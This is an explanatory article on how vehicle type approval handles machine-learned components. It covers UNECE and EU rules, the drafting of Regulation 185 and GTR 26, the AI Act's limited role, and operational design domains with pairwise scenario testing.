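# Type approval of vehicles and machinery that contain machine-learned components

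## What type approval is, and what a learned component changes

Type approval, also called homologation, is a public authority's certification that the design of a vehicle, or of a part such as a headlamp or braking system, meets the applicable technical rules. The authority checks the design once, normally on a single representative example, and the certificate then covers every unit the manufacturer builds to that design. European countries, Japan and many others require type approval before new cars can be sold, and trains, tractors and ships' equipment go through related procedures. The method was developed for mechanical and electrical products, whose behaviour follows from drawings and parts lists. Manufacturers now submit vehicles in which neural networks detect pedestrians in camera images and, in some designs, also choose the steering angle.

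### One vehicle, one certificate, many countries

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva administers the central legal text for road vehicles, a 1958 treaty. Under the current version (United Nations, 2016), the manufacturer applies for approval and an approval authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany, decides. The authority is responsible for the whole approval, but it may designate a technical service, which is a test or inspection organisation, to do the practical work. The technical service measures the vehicle in its own laboratory or supervises measurements at the manufacturer's, and it has to show skill and experience in the field the regulation covers.

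The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law for cars, vans, trucks and buses, divides the work in the same way. It makes the manufacturer responsible for every aspect of the approval, even where other firms did part of the design, so a car maker that buys its driving software from another company is still responsible for the approval.

A type approval is of little use if the cars produced differ from the one tested, so the second half of the system, conformity of production, checks that they match. Before granting an approval, the authority verifies that the manufacturer has procedures to keep production in line with the approved type, and the two agree on a plan of regular checks. The treaty requires a review at least every three years, and inspectors may pick samples at random. EU law also requires each member state to test vehicles already on the market, with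 at least one test a year for every 40,000 new registrations and a minimum of five tests a year.

Under mutual recognition, a country that applies a given UN Regulation must accept approvals that other countries granted under it, without further testing or paperwork, so a Dutch braking approval is valid in Japan. If a country finds that approved products do not conform, it tells the authority that issued the approval, which must withdraw it if the manufacturer has not corrected the problem within three months (six at most). The United Nations (1958) treaty register lists 60 parties, though some joined without binding themselves to any of the regulations. The Dutch government's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*, a treaty database entry, adds Cambodia and Mongolia in 2026. An authority's mistake about a product that is hard to judge can therefore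 affect dozens of markets.

The United States is not a party. It uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that each vehicle complies and the regulator has to find any problems once the cars are on the road. Under type approval, the manufacturer has to convince an outsider that the vehicle complies before the first sale.

### What a braking test takes for granted

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) contains the braking rules for passenger cars, and its basic test shows the classical method at its best. The technical service receives a representative car and loads it to its maximum mass. The brakes start "cold", which here means between 65 and 100 °C on the hottest axle. The road is level and has good grip. From 100 km/h, with the engine disconnected, the driver brakes with a pedal force of at most 50 decanewtons, and the stopping distance *s* in metres must satisfy

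*s* ≤ 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*²

where *v* is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the limit is 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The car must also reach a mean deceleration of 6.43 m/s². The second term of the formula is simply the distance that a steady 6.43 m/s² takes, and the first amounts to an allowance of 0.36 seconds before the deceleration sets in. The car has to stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide, without locking its wheels above 15 km/h. The testers get up to six stops, practice included, and then do it all again with the car unladen.

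Six test stops can represent the brakes of a million cars for several reasons. The requirement is a number that anyone with the right instruments can measure, and a second laboratory will get nearly the same result. Cars that leave the factory next year will have the same brakes. If the manufacturer changes them, it must notify the authority, which either accepts that the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect or asks the technical service for a further report. Testing also relies on the assumption, too obvious to need stating in the regulation, that braking is physically predictable between test points, so that if a car stops well from 100 km/h, its brakes will also work at 63 km/h.

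### What changes when the component is learned

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. In vehicles it is nearly always a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give it examples, such as camera images in which people have marked every pedestrian, measure how far its output is from the marked answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a very large number of times, and the vehicle then runs the network with the final weights.

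UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft reference document, lists perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end systems as uses of such networks in driving. A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with positions, and conventional code may then decide what to do. An end-to-end system is one large model that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. An assessor can compare a perception model's list of objects with what was actually on the road, but an end-to-end system need not produce such a list.

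The first problem with a learned component is that it is harder to set a measurable limit for it. Nobody can define a pedestrian's appearance in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network to recognise one. The training data replace a written specification, but they are only a sample of what pedestrians look like. A regulator can still require the car to stop for a pedestrian dummy at a given speed, but that requirement covers only one dummy in one kind of light.

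With a learned component, regulators can also no longer rely on physics to predict behaviour in conditions that were not tested. A network can perform very well on inputs that resemble its training data and fail on ones that do not, without any warning in the test results. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, notes in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that scenario tests can give assurance for common situations, but that this is harder for rare ones because data on them are scarce. It also warns that manufacturers may tune a system to the scenarios they expect, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. Brakes do not really have this problem, because tuning them for the 100 km/h test makes them better.

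Repeatability is more difficult. According to the ITF, machine-learning systems may behave differently even when the sensor inputs are the same. That is true of some systems, but a network with unchanging weights returns the same output for the same input, apart from small timing and rounding effects. On a test track, though, the input is never exactly the same twice. The sun moves or the dummy stands two centimetres to the left, and a small difference in the image can sometimes change the result. The technical service therefore faces much the same problem with either kind of system, and six stops are no longer conclusive.

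An assessor who doubts a result from conventional software can read the code and find the condition that triggers the brakes. A neural network's weights are a long list of numbers, and no single one of them means "pedestrian". The assessor can run the network and observe its outputs, but cannot confirm by reading the weights that it brakes for the right reason. It might, for instance, respond to the zebra crossing and ignore the person on it.

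Retraining undermines the last assumption, that the product stays as tested. Every car can carry an exact copy of the approved weights, so variation between units practically disappears, unlike with brake pads. The difficulty is with new versions. Because each weight contributes to many different outputs, a developer who retrains a network to detect cyclists better at night may also alter how it handles motorcycles by day. An engineer can say which tests a new brake pad affects, but cannot safely leave any part of a retrained network's behaviour out of the retest. This makes it very hard for the authority to judge from a description of a change whether it is likely to do harm.

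### Broken parts and working parts that fall short

Safety engineers distinguish two sources of danger, and learned components shift the balance between them. One is faults in electrical or electronic systems, which functional safety deals with. For example, Regulation 13-H covers a broken wire in an electrically controlled braking system, a fault that the car can detect and handle with its remaining brakes. If the break prevents the car from reaching its normal braking performance, the car must immediately show the driver a red warning, and the remaining brakes must still achieve a deceleration of at least 2.44 m/s² from 100 km/h.

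Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a person might cross the road carrying a large sheet of plywood. The camera and computer work, and the network runs as trained, but it does not detect the pedestrian. No warning lamp comes on, because there is no fault to detect. A second computer running the same weights would protect against a hardware failure but would miss the same person.

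Both kinds of hazard occur in learned components. According to the British Standards Institution's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the scope of the international specification ISO/PAS 8800 lists "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. The UN rules are less complete. The UK Department for Transport pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that several UN Regulations, including 13-H, require a functional safety assessment, but UNECE has no framework for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system.

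### Assistance and automation

How much a missed pedestrian matters legally depends on who is driving. A driver control assistance system (DCAS) steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task while it is active. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers DCAS. For automated driving in fully automated vehicles, the EU has the European Commission's regulation *laying down rules for the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2022), and UNECE now has UN Regulation No. 185.

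The split comes from an old division of labour that the ITF describes. Authorities have always judged the vehicle against technical standards and the driver separately, through a licence that depends on physical fitness, knowledge of the rules and a practical test. Driver assistance leaves this division intact, at least on paper, because a licensed human is there to catch what the network misses. In an automated driving system, the software takes over the role that the licence used to cover, so the approval has to cover judgement in traffic as well as brakes and steering.

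The same cameras and even the same network could sit in either kind of system. What differs is the duty on the driver, and so the amount of evidence an authority can reasonably ask of the software. That reasoning is only as good as the supervision. FIA Region I, the regional body of an international federation of motoring clubs, asks for effort on the interface between driver and car to prevent a "critical decrease of attention", in the slides of Krid (2023), in *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?*

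### Early arguments at the UN forum

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, produces UN Regulations. Governments vote in the forum, and industry and consumer bodies take part in the discussion. The forum's secretariat presented a first paper on AI in June 2018, according to UNECE (2018). Steadier work began in December 2020 in GRVA, the forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles.

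Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) proposed treating AI as software, and therefore as a design feature for which the UN should write no design requirements. The Russian expert also said that it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, objected to the word "impossible" and pointed to statistical methods and black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. But CLEPA did identify continuous learning in individual vehicles as a problem for regulators to solve. A car that keeps training itself after sale would soon no longer match the type that the authority approved.

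Participants spent much of the next two years deciding what to discuss. Canada and the engineering body SAE International wanted definitions before any guidance (UNECE, *Artificial Intelligence*), and the United States asked what the exercise would deliver. By September 2022, the American expert was questioning the need to regulate AI at all (UNECE, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

The FIA, the federation to which Krid's clubs belong, represented consumers' interests. In January 2023 it presented a draft guideline, the FIA Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2023), and called for transparency when authorities approve systems that contain AI. Two months later, Krid made firmer demands: no self-learning functions in operation, approval through real-world tests, simulations and audits, and the means to test a car throughout its life, including for software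 that detects and cheats test cycles.

In May 2023, CLEPA, which represents suppliers, and OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, replied in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* that the existing UN Regulations remained effective for machine learning as the industry then used it. Slides by Serafino Abate of Volvo Cars, *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, give the reasoning. The rules apply to functions such as steering, brakes and automated driving, and software has to pass the same tests before deployment whether a person or a training algorithm produced it. Later changes go through the established procedure for software updates. In a position paper on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, CLEPA also asked EU legislators to put any AI requirements into the existing vehicle rules and not to duplicate certification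 and testing.

Industry is right that the product stays as tested between updates if developers freeze the software before the test and seek a new approval for each relevant version. OICA had already accepted that condition in 2022, and the French expert welcomed it. But freezing the software doesn't supply the missing specification or test the rare cases that were left out, and several governments raised difficulties of this sort. The British expert mentioned the challenge of testing machine-learned systems, the French expert mentioned non-repeatability, and the Japanese expert mentioned what might happen after deployment. Canada, though, still preferred technology-neutral requirements.

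Canada, the European Commission, France, Germany and the United States commented on OICA's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That September, CLEPA, OICA and FIA Foundation submitted a revised text, *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At the November session, covered in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the United Kingdom wanted best practices added and Canada wanted more discussion. WP.29 adopted the text in June 2024 as *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which was no longer a resolution. This non-binding guidance recommends validating AI systems before deployment and returning to certification before an update significantly modifies a certified function. In March 2025 WP.29 agreed to set up an informal group on AI, after the United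 Kingdom and Germany had argued in the *Proposal to establish an informal working group* that approval authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems.

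## Finding the approval route for a road vehicle

WP.29's guidance on AI is not binding, so a manufacturer's obligations come from the rules for driving functions. Which rules apply depends on whether the driver supervises the system and where the manufacturer wants to sell the vehicle. None of the texts below has a separate approval route for neural networks.

| Instrument | Who drives | Where it counts | Position in early December 2026 |
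|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | The driver, with assistance | Countries that apply it under the 1958 treaty | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The system, on motorway-type roads | Countries that apply it under the 1958 treaty | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The system | Countries that apply it under the 1958 treaty | Not yet in force; due 30 January 2027 |
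| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The system | Countries that write it into their own law | Established 24 June 2026 |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | The system, in three uses | European Union | In force; amended March 2026 |

### Does the driver supervise?

If the driver must watch the road throughout, the system is driver assistance and belongs under Regulation 171. UNECE's text puts such systems at level 2 on SAE International's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the vehicle drives itself everywhere). Systems at level 3 and above are automated driving systems, and the driver may turn to something else only when using one of these.

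A system that drives a car across a city without intervention still counts as driver assistance if the driver has to keep watching. The manufacturer may well prefer that classification because its rules are more lenient. Regulation 171 allows for assistance systems that may not handle every country's traffic rules, on the reasoning that the driver's involvement makes up for it. Several of its requirements are only that the system "shall aim to" achieve something.

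Regulation 171 requires the car to keep the driver attentive by checking that their hands are on the wheel or their eyes are on the road, giving warnings, and stopping if the driver ignores them. Its introduction acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else, and that drivers supervise less as the system gets better. In January 2026, GRVA nevertheless endorsed wider rules that permit features the regulation had previously restricted. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the wider rules allow risky "Level 2++" technology. This objection follows from the regulation's own introduction, since each added feature gives drivers less to do without changing their legal duty.

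Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems and was the UN's first step in regulating automated driving. According to UNECE's introduction to it, the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle" for extended periods without further commands from the driver. It may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The name is misleading because many ordinary cars have a lane-keeping assistant that only nudges the steering. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, mistakenly lists Regulation 157 among the driver-assistance rules, and a manufacturer that followed it would prepare the wrong application.

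### One set of requirements under two treaties

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 voted on two texts for automated driving in general, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements are meant to be the same. There are two texts because the countries that regulate vehicles belong to two treaties. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, which provides for mutual recognition of approvals. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. GTR 26 is a model text, so nobody can obtain an approval under it. Each government decides through its own procedure whether to turn it into national law.

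Regulation 185 applies to passenger cars, buses, vans and trucks (categories M and N) and to small four-wheeled vehicles in categories L6 and L7, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Including L6 and L7 has had little practical effect so far. IMMA, the motorcycle manufacturers' association, told WP.29 that its members make no such automated vehicles. GTR 26 uses the broader vehicle classes of the 1998 treaty, categories 1 and 2. Both texts start at SAE level 3, so they cover motorway systems that hand control back to a driver as well as robotaxis with no steering wheel. They rely mainly on a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service monitoring, and much less on tests with fixed pass marks.

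Twelve members of the 1998 treaty voted for GTR 26, among them China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. The vote established the text in the treaty's registry the same day.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to all parties to the 1958 treaty in a notification dated 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The notification gives no calendar date, but six months from 30 July is 30 January 2027. With 60 to 62 parties, it would take 13 objections to block the regulation, which seems unlikely given who supported it in June. A party can accept the regulation but decline to apply it.

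No authority can grant an approval under Regulation 185 until the end of January. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month until entry into force, which cannot be right for Regulation 185. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) forecasts late 2026 or early 2027, which fits the treaty procedure better.

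The same June session amended about 90 older UN Regulations. These amendments were also necessary, because a complete car needs approvals for its brakes, steering, lights and much else, and many of those rules were written for vehicles with a driver at the wheel. The braking test in Regulation 13-H, for example, specifies the force of the driver's foot on the pedal.

Early applicants will have to work with rules that are still unfinished. GRVA's experts have drafted a guidance and interpretation document to help authorities apply Regulation 185 consistently, but WP.29 is not due to adopt it until March 2027, according to the document summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the autumn of 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The European Commission has suggested harmonising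 the audits of safety management systems and recognising the resulting certificates across borders. A successor to the group that wrote both texts first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The British expert replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country with no specialists in automated driving can therefore apply the regulation, but it then relies entirely on the judgement of the country that granted the approval.

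### The European Union's own rules

The EU has been able to approve driverless vehicles since 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which allows three uses. A fully automated vehicle may carry people or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does, carry them along a predefined route between two hubs, or park itself. Vehicles with a driver's seat also qualify, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill.

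The Commission left automated vehicles that are not fully automated to Regulation 157, which covers only motorway-type roads. Neither text therefore covers a car that drives itself on ordinary streets and hands control back while moving. For now, its manufacturer would have to try the exemption procedure for new technology in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. Regulation 185 should cover such cars once the EU applies it, which Inside Global Tech expects soon after adoption.

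A whole vehicle needs many approvals besides the one for its driving system, and a driverless vehicle could not meet the requirements for some of them. Manufacturers have avoided this problem by using the EU's small series scheme, which exempts a vehicle type from certain rules if no more than 1,500 are registered a year across the Union. That limit allows a pilot fleet in a few cities but is far too low for a mass-market car. In 2022 the Commission planned to have requirements for unlimited production ready by July 2024.

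The first of them came in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out and the car finds a space on its own. The Commission's reasons were that the technology was ready for large-scale production and that UNECE had adopted suitable steering and braking requirements for cars that people can also drive themselves. The amendment keeps the limit of 1,500 for robotaxis and hub-to-hub vehicles. But the Commission describes valet parking as the start, and the UN amendments of June 2026 have since dealt with similar obstacles for vehicles without driver controls.

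To get approval for unlimited numbers, the manufacturer has to meet a new annex. The car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and it has to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. The manufacturer also declares a "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add scenarios. This is a sensible kind of test for a learned perception system because it varies the position and the background, but it depends on a sensible declaration. If the manufacturer declared an adult, the listed tests would not involve a small child, and the authority would have to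 notice and object.

An EU approval also does not entitle anyone to run a service. Member states can still regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate and how local transport services operate them, so a robotaxi company with a valid certificate may have to negotiate with each country.

### The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Japan

In the United States, manufacturers self-certify to federal safety standards, none of which is for automated driving. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for public comment on the draft of GTR 26 in January 2026, but the law firm Sidley Austin considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas GTR 26 contains provisions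 such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". NHTSA is instead revising its 2017 voluntary guidance. Its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* opened a docket for comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and safety management systems, both central to the UN texts. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a first national performance standard is also in preparation, supported by a three-year, $5 million partnership. Vehicles without manual controls are hard to certify because existing standards were written for vehicles with a driver. Their makers can apply for an exemption, and NHTSA (2026) has proposed a brake standard that treats them separately. States have their own rules, some of which do not permit commercial driverless services, and in the summer of 2026 Congress was still debating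 how far federal law should override them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

The United Kingdom applies UN Regulations, but a vehicle also needs the transport secretary's authorisation as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in addition to type approval. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and the safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for driving offences while the system is in control. In June 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Type approval for such vehicles is also still being developed. *Approval Standards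 for AVs Non ADS Requirements overview report*, by the British transport research laboratory TRL, proposes a six-step process between the manufacturer and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the country's approval authority. The proposal has no legal force. Its steps run from choosing an approval scheme to additional checks after the compliance decision.

China is not a party to the 1958 treaty, so an approval under Regulation 185 will not be valid there. China is writing a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26, and its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that this would contain additional and more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese regulatory system. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also reports that the national standard would follow the structure of the UN text. After the vote in June, China said it was willing to implement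 the global rules. A manufacturer could probably reuse much of its safety case in China, but the additional provisions will determine how much extra work it faces.

Japan follows the UN route most closely of the four. In November 2020 its transport ministry became the first authority to approve a level 3 car, a Honda that could drive itself in motorway traffic jams. Since April 2023, companies have been able to run driverless services there with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Regulation 185 is likely to become the normal route for new systems. Japan helped lead its drafting, and in October 2026 it asked the UN group to examine whether end-to-end systems need separate provisions.

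### Why the EU's AI Act stays in the background

Cars sold in Europe do not need a second approval under the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the product laws in its Annex I, and a pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes fits that description. Makers of products in Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. But the laws on motor vehicles are in Section B, along with those on tractors, railways, marine equipment and aviation, and Article 2 of the Act exempts these products from nearly all of its provisions.

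For Section B, the Act puts the duty on the Commission. When it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under the sector laws, it must take into account the high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. For automated driving, Article 109 of the Act attaches this duty to the same legal power that the Commission used for Regulation 2022/1426. If the Commission uses that power to write new rules for robotaxis, it will have to consider the quality of training data, which a test of the finished vehicle does not examine. It will also have to decide what human oversight means for a vehicle whose remote operator is not allowed to drive it under the 2022 rules.

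"Take into account" is a weaker obligation than "comply with", and the Act sets no deadline for new vehicle rules. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment kept vehicles, tractors, rail and marine equipment in Section B. It also postponed the direct duties for high-risk products until August 2028 at the latest, which makes little difference to car makers because those duties do not apply to them.

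### Approving the driving system without the car

Under Regulation 185, authorities approve a vehicle type with its driving system installed. A software company that supplies the same system to five car makers would therefore go through much of the same assessment five times. In October 2026 the UK and the VCA submitted a paper to the UN group on approving the driving system as a separate technical unit. UNECE's working documents include a summary of the paper.

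The term comes from existing practice. A Vehicle Certification Agency guide explains that an authority can approve a device as a component if it fits any vehicle, or as a separate technical unit if the applicant has to declare which vehicle it is for. Lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems already have their own approvals, with the supplier responsible for the part and the vehicle manufacturer for its installation. According to the UK paper, the expected benefits for driving systems are that an authority could audit the supplier independently and would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle type.

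The first difficulty the paper lists is how to divide the requirements. A headlamp produces much the same beam in any car, but an automated vehicle's stopping distance depends on its tyres and brakes as well as its software, and a network trained on images from a low saloon may perform worse when the cameras are mounted on a van. Another difficulty is that one company may withhold information that the other needs.

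Legal responsibility is the hardest of these problems. EU law currently puts all of it on the vehicle manufacturer, and the new valet parking rules do so even where third parties help to operate the system. Suppose a car maker moves a camera by four centimetres, within the supplier's tolerances, and the system then fails to detect cyclists at dusk. The supplier can blame the installation, and the car maker can cite the supplier's certificate. Authorities need to know before an accident happens which of the two has to correct the fault.

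The UK suggests sharing the safety management requirements between the two companies and still validating the system in actual vehicles. This would give up part of the saving, but that seems right because a separate certificate cannot cover how a network interacts with a particular car.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, offers a partial precedent for separate approval. According to the Q&A in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, an add-on electronic unit can be approved separately only if the base vehicle already has its own approval, and different authorities may approve the different parts. The companies need a data-sharing agreement, and the unit's maker must tell the vehicle manufacturer when its support will end. With a learned driving system, the end of support could leave a car maker responsible for a network it cannot retrain. The UN group has listed separate technical units for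 its second phase of work, but Regulation 185 will enter into force without them.

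## Stating the conditions in which the system may operate

The automated-driving rules all require the applicant to declare an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which it designed the system. The approval is valid only inside that domain. The declaration also affects how demanding the assessment is. In EU law a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain, so a shuttle designed for dry daylight has to be as safe as a manually driven vehicle only in those conditions. Testers also omit any of the regulation's standard test scenarios that lie outside the domain.

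### What the applicant has to declare

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the application form has a single line for the domain and its boundary conditions. In the documentation package, the manufacturer specifies the maximum speed, the type of road, the countries or areas, and the road and weather conditions the system needs, such as no snow. The operating manual lists the restrictions for whoever runs the vehicle, and the authority attaches the manual to the certificate. The European Commission (2021) had drafted a more detailed form for urban shuttles, with a separate entry for the member states and specific areas covered by an assessment against local traffic rules.

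The manufacturer sets the limits, but the vehicle has to detect when it reaches them, so a manufacturer that declares a limit on rainfall also needs a way to measure rain. The European Commission lists seven conditions that the system must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, road and lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published non-binding guidance on these rules. Its second addendum, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), lets the manufacturer choose how to define the domain, for example as a list of streets or as a type of road, provided it can justify the choice to the authority. Either way, the evidence has to show that the system meets the requirements in the actual places included. If the manufacturer adds a town, the authority has to amend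 the approval and may want more tests, but nobody should need to repeat the verification in places that the approval already covers. The manufacturer also needs evidence on traffic rules for every member state in the domain, though the authority does not have to run tests in each of them.

The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions inside the domain. This is the most important rule for a learned component, because almost all of its domain is untested. A company that declares "urban roads in Germany" avoids many later amendments, but it then has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safe in every German town, and the addendum gives no measure of how much evidence is enough.

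According to Ciuffo and colleagues, if a local transport authority asks an operator how the vehicle will cope with conditions on local streets, its questions should be consistent with the approved domain and should not duplicate the type approval. In *Type Approval for ADS*, Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix (2026) look for mismatches of this kind between regulations and give the domain a central role in resolving them.

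Under Regulation 185, each feature of the driving system has its own operational design domain (ODD), according to the definition in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. For example, a car may have one ODD for its motorway feature and another for its parking feature. The applicant describes the ODD in the safety case. The draft regulation had an annex on ODD analysis, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

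### Standard lists of attributes

Companies can mean different things by "urban" or "good weather", so two standards supply common terms. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020, and ISO 34503 followed in 2023. iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a catalogue entry for the ISO standard, describes a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for using it to define operating domains. ISO 34503 is mainly for level 3 and 4 systems, since a level 5 system has no operating limits to specify.

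Both standards divide the world into three branches:

- **Scenery** is the fixed surroundings: zones such as school areas, the road with its lanes, surface and signs, junctions, structures such as bridges and tunnels, and temporary features such as roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, particles in the air such as fog or smoke, illumination, and connectivity, which includes satellite positioning.
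- **Dynamic elements** are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

Each branch splits further until the applicant can assign a value to an attribute. PAS 1883, for example, defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. The standards help the applicant avoid overlooking conditions such as tunnels, but the applicant chooses the limits.

### One shuttle and 65,536 combinations

Consider a small driverless shuttle that carries seated and standing passengers around a town centre at up to 20 km/h. Its manufacturer might write the domain like this:

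| Attribute | Declared limit | Values for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped 3 km loop, speed limit 30 km/h | One-way street, two-way street, bus lane, shared street |
| Junction | None with faster roads | None, give-way, traffic lights, roundabout |
| Surface | No snow, ice or flooding | Dry, damp, wet, puddles |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h | None, up to 0.5, 0.5–1.5, 1.5–2.5 mm/h |
| Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Overcast day, low sun, dusk, lamplit night |
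| Visibility | At least 100 m | Over 1,000 m, 500–1,000 m, 200–500 m, 100–200 m |
| Nearest road user | No exclusions | Pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider, car |
| Traffic | No exclusions | Empty, light, dense, queuing |

The manufacturer should add that any condition missing from the list is outside the system's operating domain. Otherwise, if the list doesn't mention level crossings, the parties could argue later about whether the approval covers them.

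Eight attributes with four values each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. At ten minutes per combination, a test track would need 455 days of non-stop work to run each one once.

Pairwise coverage requires far fewer scenes. Testers choose scenes so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and with four values per attribute, each pair has 16 combinations, so there are 448 value pairs to cover. Each scene covers 28 of them, so at least 16 scenes are needed. A standard table from experimental design covers all 448 in 32 scenes.

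Some of the pairs are impossible, such as steady rain on a dry road. Limits may also depend on each other. For example, the shuttle might be allowed to drive at 20 km/h on a dry surface but only 12 km/h on a wet one. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposes that the guidance on Regulation 185 refer to dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. Without the values, a tester cannot tell which combinations to drop.

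The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where most failures depend on one or two inputs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), found that conditions involving at most two inputs accounted for about 70% of the failures in a web server and 97% in a set of medical devices. No similar evidence exists for neural networks, whose output depends on a whole image at once.

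The method is weakest for combinations of three values. The shuttle's domain contains 56 groups of three attributes, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 3,584. Thirty-two scenes can cover at most 32 × 56 = 1,792 of them, so at least half never occur in the tests. A missing combination could be low sun, a wet road and a cyclist. The shuttle may have detected cyclists in low sun and cyclists on wet roads during the tests, but still miss a cyclist against the glare of low sun on a wet road.

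### Inside the domain but outside the data

Even all 65,536 tests would leave a gap, because people wrote the table in categories that they can see or measure, but how well a network performs depends on its training data. Rain of 2 millimetres an hour, which a meteorologist would call light, can appear in a camera image as drops on the lens, headlamps reflected in the road, or pedestrians whose hoods hide their faces. The network handles each of these only if it was trained on enough suitable examples.

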